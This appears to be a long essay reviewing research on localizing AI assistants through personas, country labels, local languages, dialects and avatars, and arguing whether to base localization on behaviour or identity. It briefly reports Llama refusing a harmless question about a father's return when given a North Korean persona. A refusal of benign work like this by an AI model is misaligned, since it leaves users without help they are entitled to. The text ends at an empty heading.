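If one persona cannot represent a country, a developer might use several. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues tried this in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), using dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people or animals. They compared the models' choices with each country's preferences in the Moral Machine experiment, an online study that collected millions of human decisions about such crashes.

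For each country, the researchers wrote four persona prompts based on World Values Survey data. Three describe a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and the fourth describes the country as a whole.

1. The model scores both options under each persona, and the method averages the scores.
2. A search looks for a small adjustment that none of the personas strongly opposes. The method runs this search twice and keeps less of the adjustment if the two results differ, which tends to happen when the personas disagree.
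3. The method blends the result with a running average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

Across 20 countries, this reduced the distance from human preferences by 10 to 24% in six of the seven models tested and by 3% in the smallest. In Microsoft's Phi-4, the distance fell from 0.454 to 0.346. A paragraph describing the country's values reduced it only to 0.452.

Dao-Sy and colleagues found that most of the gain came from averaging the four personas and from the running average. Disagreement between the personas contributed little, and removing the adjustment in step 2 slightly improved the results.

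Knowledge of the particular country also mattered less than one might expect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the method reduced the distance by about 0.09, and using the wrong country's profile made this reduction at most 0.003 smaller. In a larger version of the model, the wrong profile made the reduction about 0.02 smaller. The researchers note that less extreme decisions score better on their measure, so a method that softens every decision will improve the score even if it captures little about Brazil or Japan.

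The proposal only partly addresses flattening. It uses several views to find a better average but still returns one decision, so a user would see no more variety than before. It also requires the model's score for each possible answer, which many commercial services do not provide.

Another test, on local social norms, is more relevant to assistants. Country personas helped the model when the prompt named only the country, but the model did better without them when the prompt stated the relevant local value or rule.

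### When the user names the country

All the studies above gave the country label to the model. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) instead had the user name their country ("I am from India") and gave the assistant no persona, which is closer to how people use assistants. It put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. In one, the user's family is pressing for an arranged marriage. In another, the eldest child has a job offer abroad but ageing parents at home.

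The prompts were in English or the country's own language, with or without the sentence naming the country, and produced 840 replies. Two other AI models rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The audit then compared the ratings with a related question from the World Values Survey. For advice about arranged marriage, for example, the standard was acceptance of divorce.

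On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey values. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85, and was 0.82 for India. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the survey values, at −0.43. The survey items suggest that the Japanese are fairly secular and accept divorce, but the models gave them more group-minded advice. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models follow an old stereotype of Japan as traditional and hierarchical.

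The sizes of these gaps are unreliable. Several countries have survey values of exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which are, according to the paper, the ends of the survey's response scale. A national average could reach either end only if every respondent gave the same extreme answer. The values look more as if they were rescaled to put the most extreme countries at the ends. Japan has a 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, and since no reply can score above 5, the models could only match Japan or appear too collectivist on those four. Nigeria has a 1.00 on both marriage dilemmas, so there the models could only match it or appear too individualist.

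Comparing the replies with one another gives better evidence for the stereotype. When the prompts were in Japanese, adding "I am from Japan" lowered the average rating from 3.90 to 3.63, meaning the advice became more collectivist, although the survey put Japan at the individualist end of the ten countries. But naming the user's country also lowered the ratings for most of the other countries, which weakens this evidence. The audit also told the AI judges where each user came from, so the judges' stereotypes may have influenced the ratings.

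The audit shows that an operator can have a model adapt its advice to a country without giving the model a national identity. Across the nine countries other than the United States, adding the country to a prompt in the local language lowered the average rating from 3.94 to 3.74. However, the Japanese result suggests that describing the user does not prevent stereotypes. The prompt "The user lives in Japan" avoids falsely claiming that the assistant is Japanese, but it may still lead the model to rely on an outdated idea of what Japanese people want.

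None of these experiments tested both "You are Japanese" and "The user is Japanese" on the same questions, so they don't show which kind of label leads to better advice.

### A persona compared with the local language

An operator could also leave out the persona and have the model answer in the local language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compared the two approaches using 600 questions from an English-language forum about problems with colleagues, friends, partners and relatives. The study tested 12 languages and eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. In the persona version, the model received the question and answered in English as, for example, a native Korean speaker. In the other version, it received the question and answered in Korean, and the researchers translated the answer into English for comparison.

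One user complained that their boyfriend responds to any criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship, not attack him. The Korean persona's answer told him to take responsibility instead of defending himself.

Overall, the personas used more positive and friendly words, but they gave less concrete advice, paid less attention to the other person's feelings, and helped less with planning and thinking through the consequences. In a separate test, the models chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and taking a less direct approach such as mediation or compromise.

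| Version | Confront (%) | Withdraw (%) | Less direct approach (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1 | 13.9 | 52.0 |
| Native-speaker persona in English | 32.3 | 14.3 | 53.4 |
| Local language | 28.8 | 13.5 | 57.6 |

The personas stayed closer to the ordinary English answers. They changed the rate of confrontation by 1.8 points, while using the local language changed it by 5.3. Both shifts are small, but they suggest that asking in English for a Korean speaker mostly produces the usual English advice in a warmer tone.

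Won and Hu did not ask real speakers what they would advise, so the results do not show that the local-language answers were better or more Korean. Translation may also explain some of the differences in style. The researchers found the same pattern when they kept only the best-translated questions, but they did not check how well the answers were translated. This objection applies less to the choice between three actions.

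Using the local language does not guarantee local values either. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, prompts in the user's own language made Claude's advice more collectivist than English prompts naming the same country, but they made Gemini's more individualist. Models may also answer less accurately in some languages, as happened with questions in Igbo. A user who writes in Korean still needs a reply in Korean, but nothing in these results suggests that adding a Korean persona would improve it.

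### Personas compared with people's own accounts

Values surveys leave out much of what people might expect a local persona to get right, such as how an event would feel. *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues, 2025) prompted four models to answer as people of 110 nationalities and name the main emotion they would feel in each of 7,665 events that real people had described. The models, Gemma2-9B, Llama3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini, were small or are now old.

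When the models could name any emotion, their answers followed regional patterns. They named shame more often for personas from Asia and the Pacific, fear and joy for African personas, and embarrassment for Western European ones. For a big fight with parents, Gemma named anger for its American persona and sadness for its Zambian one.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues then compared the personas with people from 16 countries, this time offering seven emotions to choose from. The personas matched people's own reports in 85 to 98% of cases for joy and 75 to 95% for sadness, but in 33 to 66% for anger and 20 to 65% for shame. Although the models associated Asia with shame, Chinese personas identified only 34% of the events in which Chinese respondents had felt it.

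Joy was by far the easiest emotion to identify because it was the only positive one on the list. Shame, guilt and anger can all follow from the same quarrel, and even someone from the same country might guess wrong. The comparison with people also included no persona without a nationality, so the low scores do not show that the nationality labels caused the errors. The regional patterns are stronger evidence of stereotyping, because every persona was given the same events.

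Llama also refused more often when it was assigned certain nationalities. With a North Korean persona, it refused to answer a question about how it would feel when a father came home after a long illness.

*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) studied identities within one country. Seven models took on identities such as a woman, a Buddhist or a supporter of one of the two main parties, and answered questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh. People who identified with the same groups answered the same questions. Three Bangladeshi annotators then judged whether each reply answered the question fully.

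Raters judged about 87% of the people's answers to be good, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5, the best model, and 37.3% for the worst, AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large. People also scored higher than GPT-5 for credibility (6.2 out of 7 against 5.5) and higher than any of the models for empathy. The models wrote more cheerfully, using words such as "harmony" and "freedom" more often and "corruption" and "violence" less. That tone may be one reason they seemed less credible on questions about coups and communal violence.

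This is a more direct test than a comparison of survey averages, because local people judged what the personas wrote. But it again lacks a version without a persona, so GPT-5 might have done just as badly without one. The prompt also told the models to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", the same instruction that accompanied large drops in accuracy on exam questions in 2023. Some questions were about the 2024 uprising and the government that followed, which older models may have known little about. The results show that these personas were poor substitutes for Bangladeshis, but not how much the label contributed to that.

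### What survey agreement shows about an assistant

A model's position on the cultural map has to be reasonably stable before anyone can draw conclusions from it. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the ten-question method with 12 models and no country labels, varying the wording and tone of the prompts and running the same prompt repeatedly. For each model and question, they added the spread of answers across runs to the spread across wordings, and divided the sum by the spread between models. The result was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so in those cases the noise was larger than the differences between models that the method is supposed to detect.

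Changing only the tone of the prompt, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, while the average improvement from naming a country in GPT-4o was 0.85. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings and many countries, and Jordan's improvement of 3.74 is larger than any tone effect Nguyen and Ahmad found. But an operator that tries one prompt for one country and sees an improvement of half a unit has little evidence that naming the country helped.

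Even a stable match shows only that a model can report what people in a country tend to tell interviewers. Comparing the model's answers with theirs can show that its default answers assume Western values, or that a country label has made them worse, as it did for Finland. The comparison is weaker evidence about the advice a model gives. Tao and colleagues warn that although people's survey answers correlate with what they do, a model's answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversations.

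Agreement may also be the wrong aim. In one of the audit's dilemmas, a user has had severe anxiety for almost a year. A doctor has recommended a therapist, but the user's family say going would bring shame on them. The audit's standard for this dilemma is how religious the country is. For a Nigerian user, a reply that supports seeing the therapist therefore counts as too individualist, although it may well be the most helpful one.

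*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that models judged the same symptoms of depression to be more severe, and were more likely to suggest a therapist, when prompted in English than in Chinese. The study notes that this is consistent with research on people's attitudes to mental health. A model that reflected Chinese attitudes more faithfully might therefore direct fewer people to treatment.

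Dao-Sy and colleagues say of their own method that "alignment is not legitimacy". A majority's preference does not settle what should happen to an individual, who may not share it and may be asking for advice for that reason. An assistant helping the anxious user needs to understand why the family might object and how to talk to them. Survey data can help with that, and the assistant can use it without answering as a family member would.

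## How people respond to an assistant's perceived race and dialect

Users may trust an assistant more or less because of its face, voice or dialect, and may associate it with a racial group even if the operator has given it no identity. Experiments on models cannot show how users will react.

### The race people give to a faceless assistant

In 2020, Cave and Dihal argued in *The Whiteness of AI* that people usually portray AI as White. A summary by the University of Cambridge, where both worked, gives examples including stock images, film robots and the dialects of virtual assistants. It also reports their concern that such portrayals leave people of colour out of the imagined future.

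That argument was about portrayals, and users might think differently about a system they cannot see. In *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence*, Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2026) tested whether people associate AI with a race when it has no face, voice or name. They ran five main studies and eight supplementary ones, according to *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026).

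The first study included 459 US adults, with equal numbers of White, Black, Asian, and Hispanic or Latino participants. They chose which of six racial or ethnic categories they associated with AI and with each of five related technologies, such as chatbots, robots and self-driving cars. On average, they chose White for 72% of the technologies. The researchers compared this with a benchmark of 50%, which is strict, since someone choosing at random would pick White about 17% of the time.

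A list of races can prompt people to name one, so the second study gave 465 other adults an empty text box. They named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were White. That means about 53% of all answers were White, compared with 72% in the first study. The list probably inflated the earlier figure. In both studies, participants tended to see the technologies as White regardless of their own race.

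The text box did not remove the problem entirely, because the question still asked for a racial or ethnic group. In a supplementary study with a "no race" button, people who chose a race were still more likely to choose White. This is good evidence that people who give AI a race usually make it White, but weaker evidence that users think about race at all when they ask a chatbot for a recipe.

Participants in Japan and India also tended to associate faceless AI with Whiteness. In the United States, some people may have chosen White because it is the largest group, but that cannot explain the results in Japan or India. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz suggest that people stereotypically link Whiteness with intelligence and technical skill, and that they guess at who programs AI, who uses it and whose knowledge goes into it. The second reason does not require anyone to believe that a chatbot is itself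 White, since a participant in Mumbai may just be thinking of the American companies that make it.

People who associated AI with Whiteness also tended to trust its recommendations more, although this correlation does not show which causes the other. The researchers also described identical systems as trained on different people's data, and participants gave less intellectually demanding work to those supposedly trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to those supposedly trained on data from White adults or people of unspecified race. Doubts about whether one group's data was enough would not explain this difference, because they would also have applied to the system described as trained on White adults' data. Advertising an assistant as trained on a minority group's data could therefore lower customers' opinion of it, even if it has no ethnic persona.

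Research on robots, whose colour people can see, is more divided. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* describes a 2026 experiment in which Americans chose robots for four workplaces. The robots differed only in colour. People chose silver or teal about half the time, but when they chose a skin tone, their choices followed stereotypes, such as a Black athlete or a Latino labourer. In a 2022 study by other researchers, however, skin tone had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped a humanoid robot. The anthropologist Lionel Obadia, who observes people with real robots in Europe and Asia, has not found race to be a significant factor and doubts that American results apply elsewhere. The findings from Japan and India give some reason to think they do, but Obadia also points out that people may behave differently outside an experiment.

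Sometimes the model itself claims to have a race. In 2023, ChatGPT told the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji "I am a white male", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs*. One reply does not show how often ChatGPT made such claims, but operators cannot assume that a model won't claim a race just because the system prompt doesn't mention one.

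### An assistant that writes in the user's dialect

Defenders of identity-based design expect a familiar way of speaking to put people at ease. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not Like Us, Hunty* with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, the words and phrases associated with LGBTQ communities in the United States. The researchers expected people to trust an assistant more, and rely on it more, if it used their own group's way of speaking.

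Each participant used two assistants, one speaking standard American English and the other the participant's sociolect. They watched two short video clips, one of people passing a basketball and one of a card trick, and answered hard questions about small details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. The assistant suggested an answer to each question, which participants could accept or work out for themselves. The researchers measured reliance as the proportion of suggestions a participant accepted. To discourage blind acceptance, they told participants they would earn points for accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, but they never counted any points.

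GPT-4 wrote the wording in advance. A standard suggestion combined a friendly opening, such as "I'd be happy to help", with a moderately confident phrase, such as "I would say it's". GPT-4 translated these into African American English, and the researchers kept ten versions that at least four of five checkers recognized as that dialect. For Queer slang, they told GPT-4 to imitate celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul.

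The researchers calculated the results only for people who had recognised the sociolect, about 400 in each group. The table gives the effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Positive numbers favour the standard-English assistant.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
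|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.12 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Trust | 0.19 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction | 0.20 | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Less frustration | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Social presence (a sense of connection) | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Preference between the two | 0.44 | 0.01 (not significant) |

Speakers of African American English favoured the standard-English assistant on every measure except social presence, where there was no clear difference. They preferred it fairly strongly when they had to choose, but the assistant's dialect had very little effect on their behaviour. Queer slang speakers felt more connected to the assistant that used their slang, but found it more frustrating and did not trust it more. According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the standard-English assistant, but for Queer slang speakers the difference could easily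 be chance (*p* = 0.09).

The results also suggest that how much people like an assistant is a poor predictor of how much they rely on it. Satisfaction had the strongest correlation with reliance among speakers of African American English, at 0.29 for the dialect assistant and 0.38 for the standard one. Squaring these figures shows that satisfaction accounts for only about 8% and 14% of the variation in reliance.

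### Why participants preferred standard English

Participants explained their preferences in their own words, and the researchers sorted the comments by theme. Speakers of African American English most often described the standard assistant as easy to understand (15.6% of comments), formal (11.6%) or reliable (5.4%). One participant wrote that it "sounds normal and like an actual AI".

In about 9% of comments about the dialect assistant, participants said it resonated with them, and one wrote that its answers "felt more like me talking". Others called it unnatural or a joke. One participant disliked the idea of AI using such language, especially if the programmer wasn't Black, an objection similar to the public one about Liv. Another thought the assistant did not know "how to speak proper English".

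These comments point to different problems. A more fluent model could fix a bad imitation of the dialect, but it would not resolve the objection to who programmed the assistant. The remark about proper English repeats an old prejudice against African American English, which linguists regard as a variety with its own consistent grammar. An operator who follows the majority's preference for standard English may therefore be respecting some users' dignity while deferring to other users' low opinion of their own dialect, and the preference score does not distinguish between them.

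Poor imitation probably explains some of the results. Because the checkers chose phrases they could easily recognise as African American English, the final set may have overrepresented the dialect's most obvious features. Queer slang speakers had even more reason to complain, since their assistant was imitating drag performers. One pointed out that people who use the slang "don't talk like that constantly". But 32% of this group's comments about the slang assistant expressed positive emotions, and one participant wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!"

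The task also matters. Participants did not chat with the assistants, so they saw the dialect without having used it first. They also saw it in a factual quiz, and one participant said that slang has "a time and a place" and did not belong there. Someone who writes to an AI companion in African American English every evening might react quite differently to a reply in the same dialect.

### When the dialect is spoken

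Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, tested African American English in text and speech. They took 100 existing conversations from five areas where companies use chatbots, including health care, education and customer assistance. Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each rewrote the chatbot's lines at three strengths of dialect, making nine text chatbots. Speakers of African American English rated these chatbots against one using standard English, on qualities such as warmth, trustworthiness and suitability for the role.

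In text, the dialect chatbots often did worse than the standard one, much as Basoah and colleagues found. The spoken chatbots had either a standard American voice or an African American woman's voice, which the researchers combined with standard English or one of the three strengths of dialect. Raters favoured the African American voice with subtle features of the dialect.

The difference between text and speech may come from how the models wrote the dialect. Changes meant to represent pronunciation were the most common kind, with more than three in each turn at the highest strength. Most people who drop the *d* in "hand" when talking still type it, so writing "han'" looks like a deliberate performance. A voice can convey the accent without odd spellings, so it needs fewer marked features to sound local.

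In every conversation, the human user wrote standard English, and the recordings gave that user a standard American voice. Raters therefore judged a chatbot that used African American English with someone who did not. Many people who speak two languages or dialects would switch to the one the other person was using, so the stronger dialect may have seemed out of place for social as well as linguistic reasons. Raters also read or heard finished conversations instead of holding their own, which kept the content equal but left out the experience of being answered in one's own dialect.

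Both studies concern one American dialect with a particular history of mockery, so they provide little evidence of how customers in Lagos would react to Nigerian Pidgin. The contrast between text and speech is more likely to apply to other dialects, since any dialect that people mainly speak can look strange when a model writes it.

### Matching an avatar to the user

Designers who match an avatar's race to the user's are applying an idea from human relationships. Finch and colleagues cite research in which professionals and clients of the same ethnicity had better rapport and more trust. They also cite two studies in which an avatar with the user's skin tone raised satisfaction or engagement.

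The effect did not appear in a more realistic test. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) held simulated job interviews with 215 Black and White people in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. A lifelike avatar of a Black or White man or woman interviewed each person for about three minutes for a customer support job. The avatar ran on GPT-4o-mini and could respond to what the applicant said. Every interview ended with a scripted rejection from the avatar.

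Before the rejection, applicants rated their trust in the interviewer on a 7-point scale. Average trust ranged from 5.44 to 5.53, with no detectable difference based on whether the avatar shared the applicant's race, gender, both or neither.

After the rejection, applicants whose interviewer avatar was of another race were more inclined to think that their ethnicity had affected how it treated them. They gave an average rating of 2.19 on a 5-point scale, compared with 1.82 for those of the same race as the avatar. Both figures are below the midpoint of 3, so on average both groups disagreed that ethnicity had mattered. Applicants also rated the decision as less fair when they shared only their race or only their gender with the avatar (2.62 and 2.64) than when they shared both or neither (2.92 and 2.90). The researchers suggest that this odd pattern arises because mixed cues attract more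 scrutiny, but they tested many outcomes, so a result with a *p*-value of 0.030 could be due to chance.

The avatar's race had a clearer effect on trust than matching did. Applicants rated the Black avatars 5.64 for competence-related trust and the White ones 5.28. In earlier research, customers were also more satisfied with a chatbot when its avatar was Black than when the same bot appeared to be White or Asian, according to GW Today's *In Interactions with AI, Does Race Matter?* (2023). University of Georgia's *Racial stereotypes vary in digital interactions* adds that participants saw the Black bots as the most competent, even though they had reported a common stereotype of Black people as less competent than White people.

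People may have expected less of the Black bot and been pleasantly surprised, in which case its high ratings depend on a prejudice. They may also have rated it highly to avoid seeming prejudiced. Neither explanation would give a company much reason to choose a Black avatar.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the lower status that people gave to systems trained on Black and Latino adults' data. People rated the interviewer after a pleasant conversation, but they decided what work those systems were fit for from a description alone. Direct experience of a competent assistant may override an assumption about its training.

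All four avatars in the job interviews had the same standard American voice settings, which also helps to separate race from dialect. Applicants trusted a Black avatar with that voice, whereas speakers of African American English trusted an assistant less when it wrote in their dialect. The comparison is rough because the studies had different participants, but it suggests that people object less to an assistant that looks Black than to one that writes in African American English.

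Users may also have different reasons for choosing an assistant that looks like them. In the experiment with coloured robots, White and Asian participants who had picked a robot of their own skin tone tended to say that it made them feel calm or that they liked the colour. Black participants who had picked a dark robot more often said that it looked strong or useful. A company that matches avatars to users to create warmth may therefore not succeed with everyone.

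### When users choose the identity themselves

People who use AI companions, chatbots designed for friendship or romance, might be the most receptive to an ethnic persona. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang and colleagues asked 12 such users in the United States to create a companion by entering its name, race and gender. Most gave it their own background. One Asian participant said it was easier to make friends with someone similar.

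Participants then tried two versions of the companion without knowing how they differed. The researchers had told one to act out its assigned race and bring it up naturally, and the other that it had no specified race and must not imply one, even when asked. In one reply, the version that acted out its race wrote that "growing up as an Asian woman" had taught it to balance gratitude with boundaries. Some participants found such references "forced" or disorienting, although one thought this version felt accurate.

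The vast majority of people preferred the version whose prompt left out race, and only one preferred the version that acted out its race. Some felt that the version without a race in its prompt was better at playing the race they had chosen. They could see that race on the screen throughout, so they may have supplied the identity themselves. Leaving out the label made the character more convincing to some users, the opposite of what an operator who writes "You are a Yoruba man" would expect.

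Twelve interviews are too few to show how companion users in general feel, and the questions made race unusually prominent. In early trials, participants acted out everyday scenes such as meeting at a party, and race hardly mattered, so the researchers replaced these scenes with questions about violence and obedience from their questionnaires on aggression and submissiveness. The early trials may be closer to how people normally use a companion.

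Not all the participants wanted race to disappear. One disliked that the version without a race made no attempt at cultural alignment and hoped for something in between. Others expected differences in small things such as food and sport. Participants most disliked a companion that kept announcing its identity, so an assistant could meet much of the demand for cultural alignment by knowing the culture well and letting the user raise it.

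### Understanding a dialect without speaking it

Many African American English speakers prefer standard replies but may still want to write in their own dialect. An assistant can understand a dialect and reply in a standard variety, as many people do at work. Understanding the dialect is a more basic requirement than replying in the preferred style, because a user who has to rephrase every question gets worse service whatever style the answers are in.

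Basoah and colleagues cite research showing that language models have difficulty interpreting and producing African American English. Finch and colleagues note that such difficulties may discourage African Americans from using chatbots at all.

A model can also understand what someone writes but judge them for their dialect. In *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases*, Gupta describes a study in which models tended to praise Black people when race was mentioned openly but to insult people who used African American English. A developer who only asked a model what it thought of Black people would get a reassuring answer and could miss the prejudice, as with ChatGPT-3.5's prejudice about disability.

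This bias is a more serious problem for an assistant than an awkward accent. If a user describes a problem with a landlord in African American English, a model that associates the dialect with low status might take the complaint less seriously or give simpler advice. The reply could be in standard English, so the user couldn't tell that a differently worded question would have got a better answer. Teaching the assistant to reply in dialect would not correct the bias, and the friendly tone might hide it.

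Finch and colleagues separated writing a reply from putting it into dialect. The chatbot first writes its reply in standard English, and a model then changes only the style, to keep stereotypes associated with the dialect from altering the content. An operator could use the same two steps in a product, but they would protect only the reply. The model must still read the user's original message, and any dialect in it may bias the model's judgement.

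An operator could have the model detect a user's dialect and reply in it automatically, but this means guessing the person's background from their writing. One of the companion users worried that a chatbot might infer their race from their data and use it to target its answers. Letting users choose a voice or style avoids the guess, and an assistant that understands dialect well is no less useful if it waits to be asked.

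### Whether more trust is a benefit

Most of these experiments treat trust as something for a designer to increase. That makes sense only if the assistant deserves it. Suppose an assistant gives the right answer with probability *a*, and a user working alone gets it with probability *u*. If the user accepts a proportion *r* of the assistant's answers and cannot tell the good ones from the bad, the proportion of final answers that are right is

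*ra* + (1 − *r*)*u*.

Greater reliance therefore improves the result when *a* is larger than *u* and worsens it when *a* is smaller. This matters for localization because a model may be least accurate in the language or dialect that users find most familiar. Llama 3.3, for example, answered about 99% of the questions about Igbo culture correctly in English but 46% in Igbo. A familiar Igbo voice might lead a user who would get 60% right alone to accept 70% of the model's answers instead of 50%. The user's final score would then rise from about 80% to 87% if the model were as accurate as it is in English, but fall from about 53% to 50% at its accuracy in Igbo.

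Basoah and colleagues promised participants points for accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, but their measure of reliance counts every accepted suggestion, right or wrong. The slightly lower reliance on the dialect assistant could therefore be a harm, if participants ignored good advice because of how it sounded, or a benefit, if the dialect made them check more carefully.

People who trust a system more may also check it less. Dolan mentions a 2026 survey in which employees who trusted AI decision tools more also reported putting less effort into evaluating decisions themselves. One of the companion users gave a similar warning about race, saying that a persona designed to gain trust is "biasing people to trust you". Such trust can have little to do with merit. In the job interviews, applicants rated their trust in the interviewer at about 5.5 out of 7 shortly before it announced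 a decision that the researchers had fixed in advance.

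## Whether localization should rest on behaviour or on identity

An operator who wants an assistant to suit users in Lagos can either write down how it should behave or tell it to be a Lagosian. The case for writing down the behaviour has four premises: operators can describe what users need as behaviour, an identity label brings in traits nobody asked for, people can check and correct behaviour, and any claim by software to belong to a group is false. All four are at least partly right, but some support the case less than they seem to.

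### Testing the case for behaviour

For law, prices and official procedures, an operator can write clear instructions for how the assistant should behave. Manners are harder to specify. "Warn users not to spray banknotes" is easy to write, but few people could write down how much small talk should come before a request for money, or when "I'll see what I can do" means no. A label is shorter. Naming Jordan moved GPT-4o's survey answers most of the way to Jordanians' answers, without anyone having to list what Jordanians believe. "The user lives in Amman" might work just as well, but the survey experiments did not test it.

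Labels bring in unrequested traits, such as the submissiveness that models gave to Asian men, but language does too. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, examined three open models layer by layer as they answered questions about everyday life in eight languages. In the later layers, the models increasingly chose the answer typical of a country associated with the language, such as Indonesia for Indonesian. Behaviour-based localization therefore removes only one source of hidden assumptions, because an operator who drops the label still has to use the language.

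The premise about checking has some practical support. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec, the company's published description of how they should behave. Nobody could write such a test for "be Yoruba" without first deciding what a Yoruba person would do in each situation, and those decisions would already amount to a list of conduct. However, an operator could still use the label, test the assistant against that list, and keep the label if the assistant passed. The premise therefore makes behaviour the standard for judging an assistant, but still allows a label as a means of meeting that standard.

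The premise about false claims is the hardest to dispute, but it rules out the least. Software has no childhood in Surulere, so an assistant that mentions one misleads the user unless the user understands that this is fiction. The premise excludes claims to belong to a group, but not a Yoruba name or a Lagos accent. Developers' rules on posing as human are about as narrow. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets operators give the model another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A chatbot that called itself "a proud Yoruba AI" would follow that rule but still suggest a heritage it doesn't have.

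### The case for identity

Defenders of identity can reply that an assistant without a label is not neutral. People tend to picture faceless AI as White, and an unlabelled assistant's advice may fit some groups better than others. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven models about 120,000 artificial requests for advice on American universities or on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"), some only hinted at it, and some gave no clue. The researchers then looked up the share of students or residents in each recommended place who belonged to the user's group.

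White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, while Black, Hispanic and Asian users got noticeably different ones when they mentioned theirs. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the default favours White users, who get well-matched advice without having to mention their race. Population explains some of this, since White Americans are the country's largest group and any list of its universities will include many where they are the majority. But the finding is still a good reason not to assume that leaving identity out removes bias.

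A Black persona would be a poor remedy, because it would leave the default unchanged for everyone else and might add new clichés. The operator should instead correct the university recommendations, but no list of universities is obviously neutral, and better recommendations wouldn't necessarily stop people from picturing a White assistant.

Representation may also matter to people for its own sake. If every assistant sounds Californian, users elsewhere may reasonably feel that nobody built the technology with them in mind. An operator can partly address this with local voices, local examples and local staff, none of which requires the software to claim a family it doesn't have. The few companion users interviewed for *Stereotypically Yours* mostly preferred a version with no race in its prompt, which slightly supports this approach. But a designer abroad is badly placed to tell Yoruba users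 that a familiar voice should be enough.

Another argument for giving a model an identity is that some manners are hard to list. People learn these by growing up among others who have them, and a description of a person might lead a model to produce the whole pattern at once. So far the evidence for this is poor. When Won and Hu asked models to answer in English as native Korean speakers, they mostly got the usual English advice in a warmer tone. Sample conversations written by local people are a more promising way to convey what rules leave out, because a model can imitate a pattern that nobody has put into words. But good examples take time and money to produce, so small companies will be tempted to use a one-line identity label instead, even if it works less well.

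The last argument is that the complaint about outsiders imitating a group is much weaker when the group's own members are in charge. *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, describes several projects that build language technology for their own communities. In the Masakhane Research Foundation, which has more than 1,000 participants from 30 African countries, local communities manage the research and development. Fabro Steibel, who directs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, values such work partly because it lets people produce technology and not only consume it.

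The article describes local data, languages and control, but no chatbot that claims to be African or Brazilian. A community can therefore govern its own assistant without giving it a regional or ethnic identity. But if the community decides that it wants the assistant to have one, people who would base localization on behaviour have no good answer, because their view that users only need the right conduct is then an outsider's opinion about what the community's members need.

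### When a rule about conduct is itself a stereotype

The most difficult objection to behaviour-based localization is that a rule about behaviour can still be a stereotype. The rule "be indirect with Japanese users" stereotypes Japanese people, even though a tester can check whether the assistant follows it and the assistant does not claim to be Japanese.

A caricatured persona gives users a false picture of a group, but a rule that adapts the assistant's behaviour to a user's group is in one way worse, because it changes how the assistant treats each user. Someone in Osaka who asks whether their business plan has a fatal flaw might get a vaguer answer than someone in Ohio. This can happen even if no operator writes such a rule, since models already gave more group-minded advice when a user writing in Japanese mentioned being from Japan.

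A rule of this kind is only as good as the share of people it fits. Suppose a proportion *p* of Japanese users want indirect answers, an unwanted style costs a user *L*, and being asked about style costs *c*. Following the rule costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so the assistant should ask instead whenever

*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*.

Nigeria's law on banknotes applies to everyone in the country, so *p* is 1 for that rule and the assistant has no reason to ask. If *p* were 0.6 (an invented figure) for indirectness, asking would be better whenever the bother of being asked was less than 40% of the harm done by the wrong style. An operator can therefore safely tie local law and prices to a place, but should be much more careful about tying manners to a nationality.

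Many rules about manners can refer to the situation instead of the user's nationality, such as "If the user softens criticism, soften yours." If a user is writing to a client in Japan, the assistant could mention that a flat refusal may seem rude and offer a gentler version. This still generalises about Japanese clients, but the user can see the generalisation, may know the client personally, and can ignore the advice.

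This is only a partial answer. Some generalisations will be wrong, and a user who doesn't know the country can't tell which. An operator who wrote a separate rule for each of fifty nationalities would avoid caricaturing the assistant, but the rules would stereotype its users.

### Reducing the guesswork

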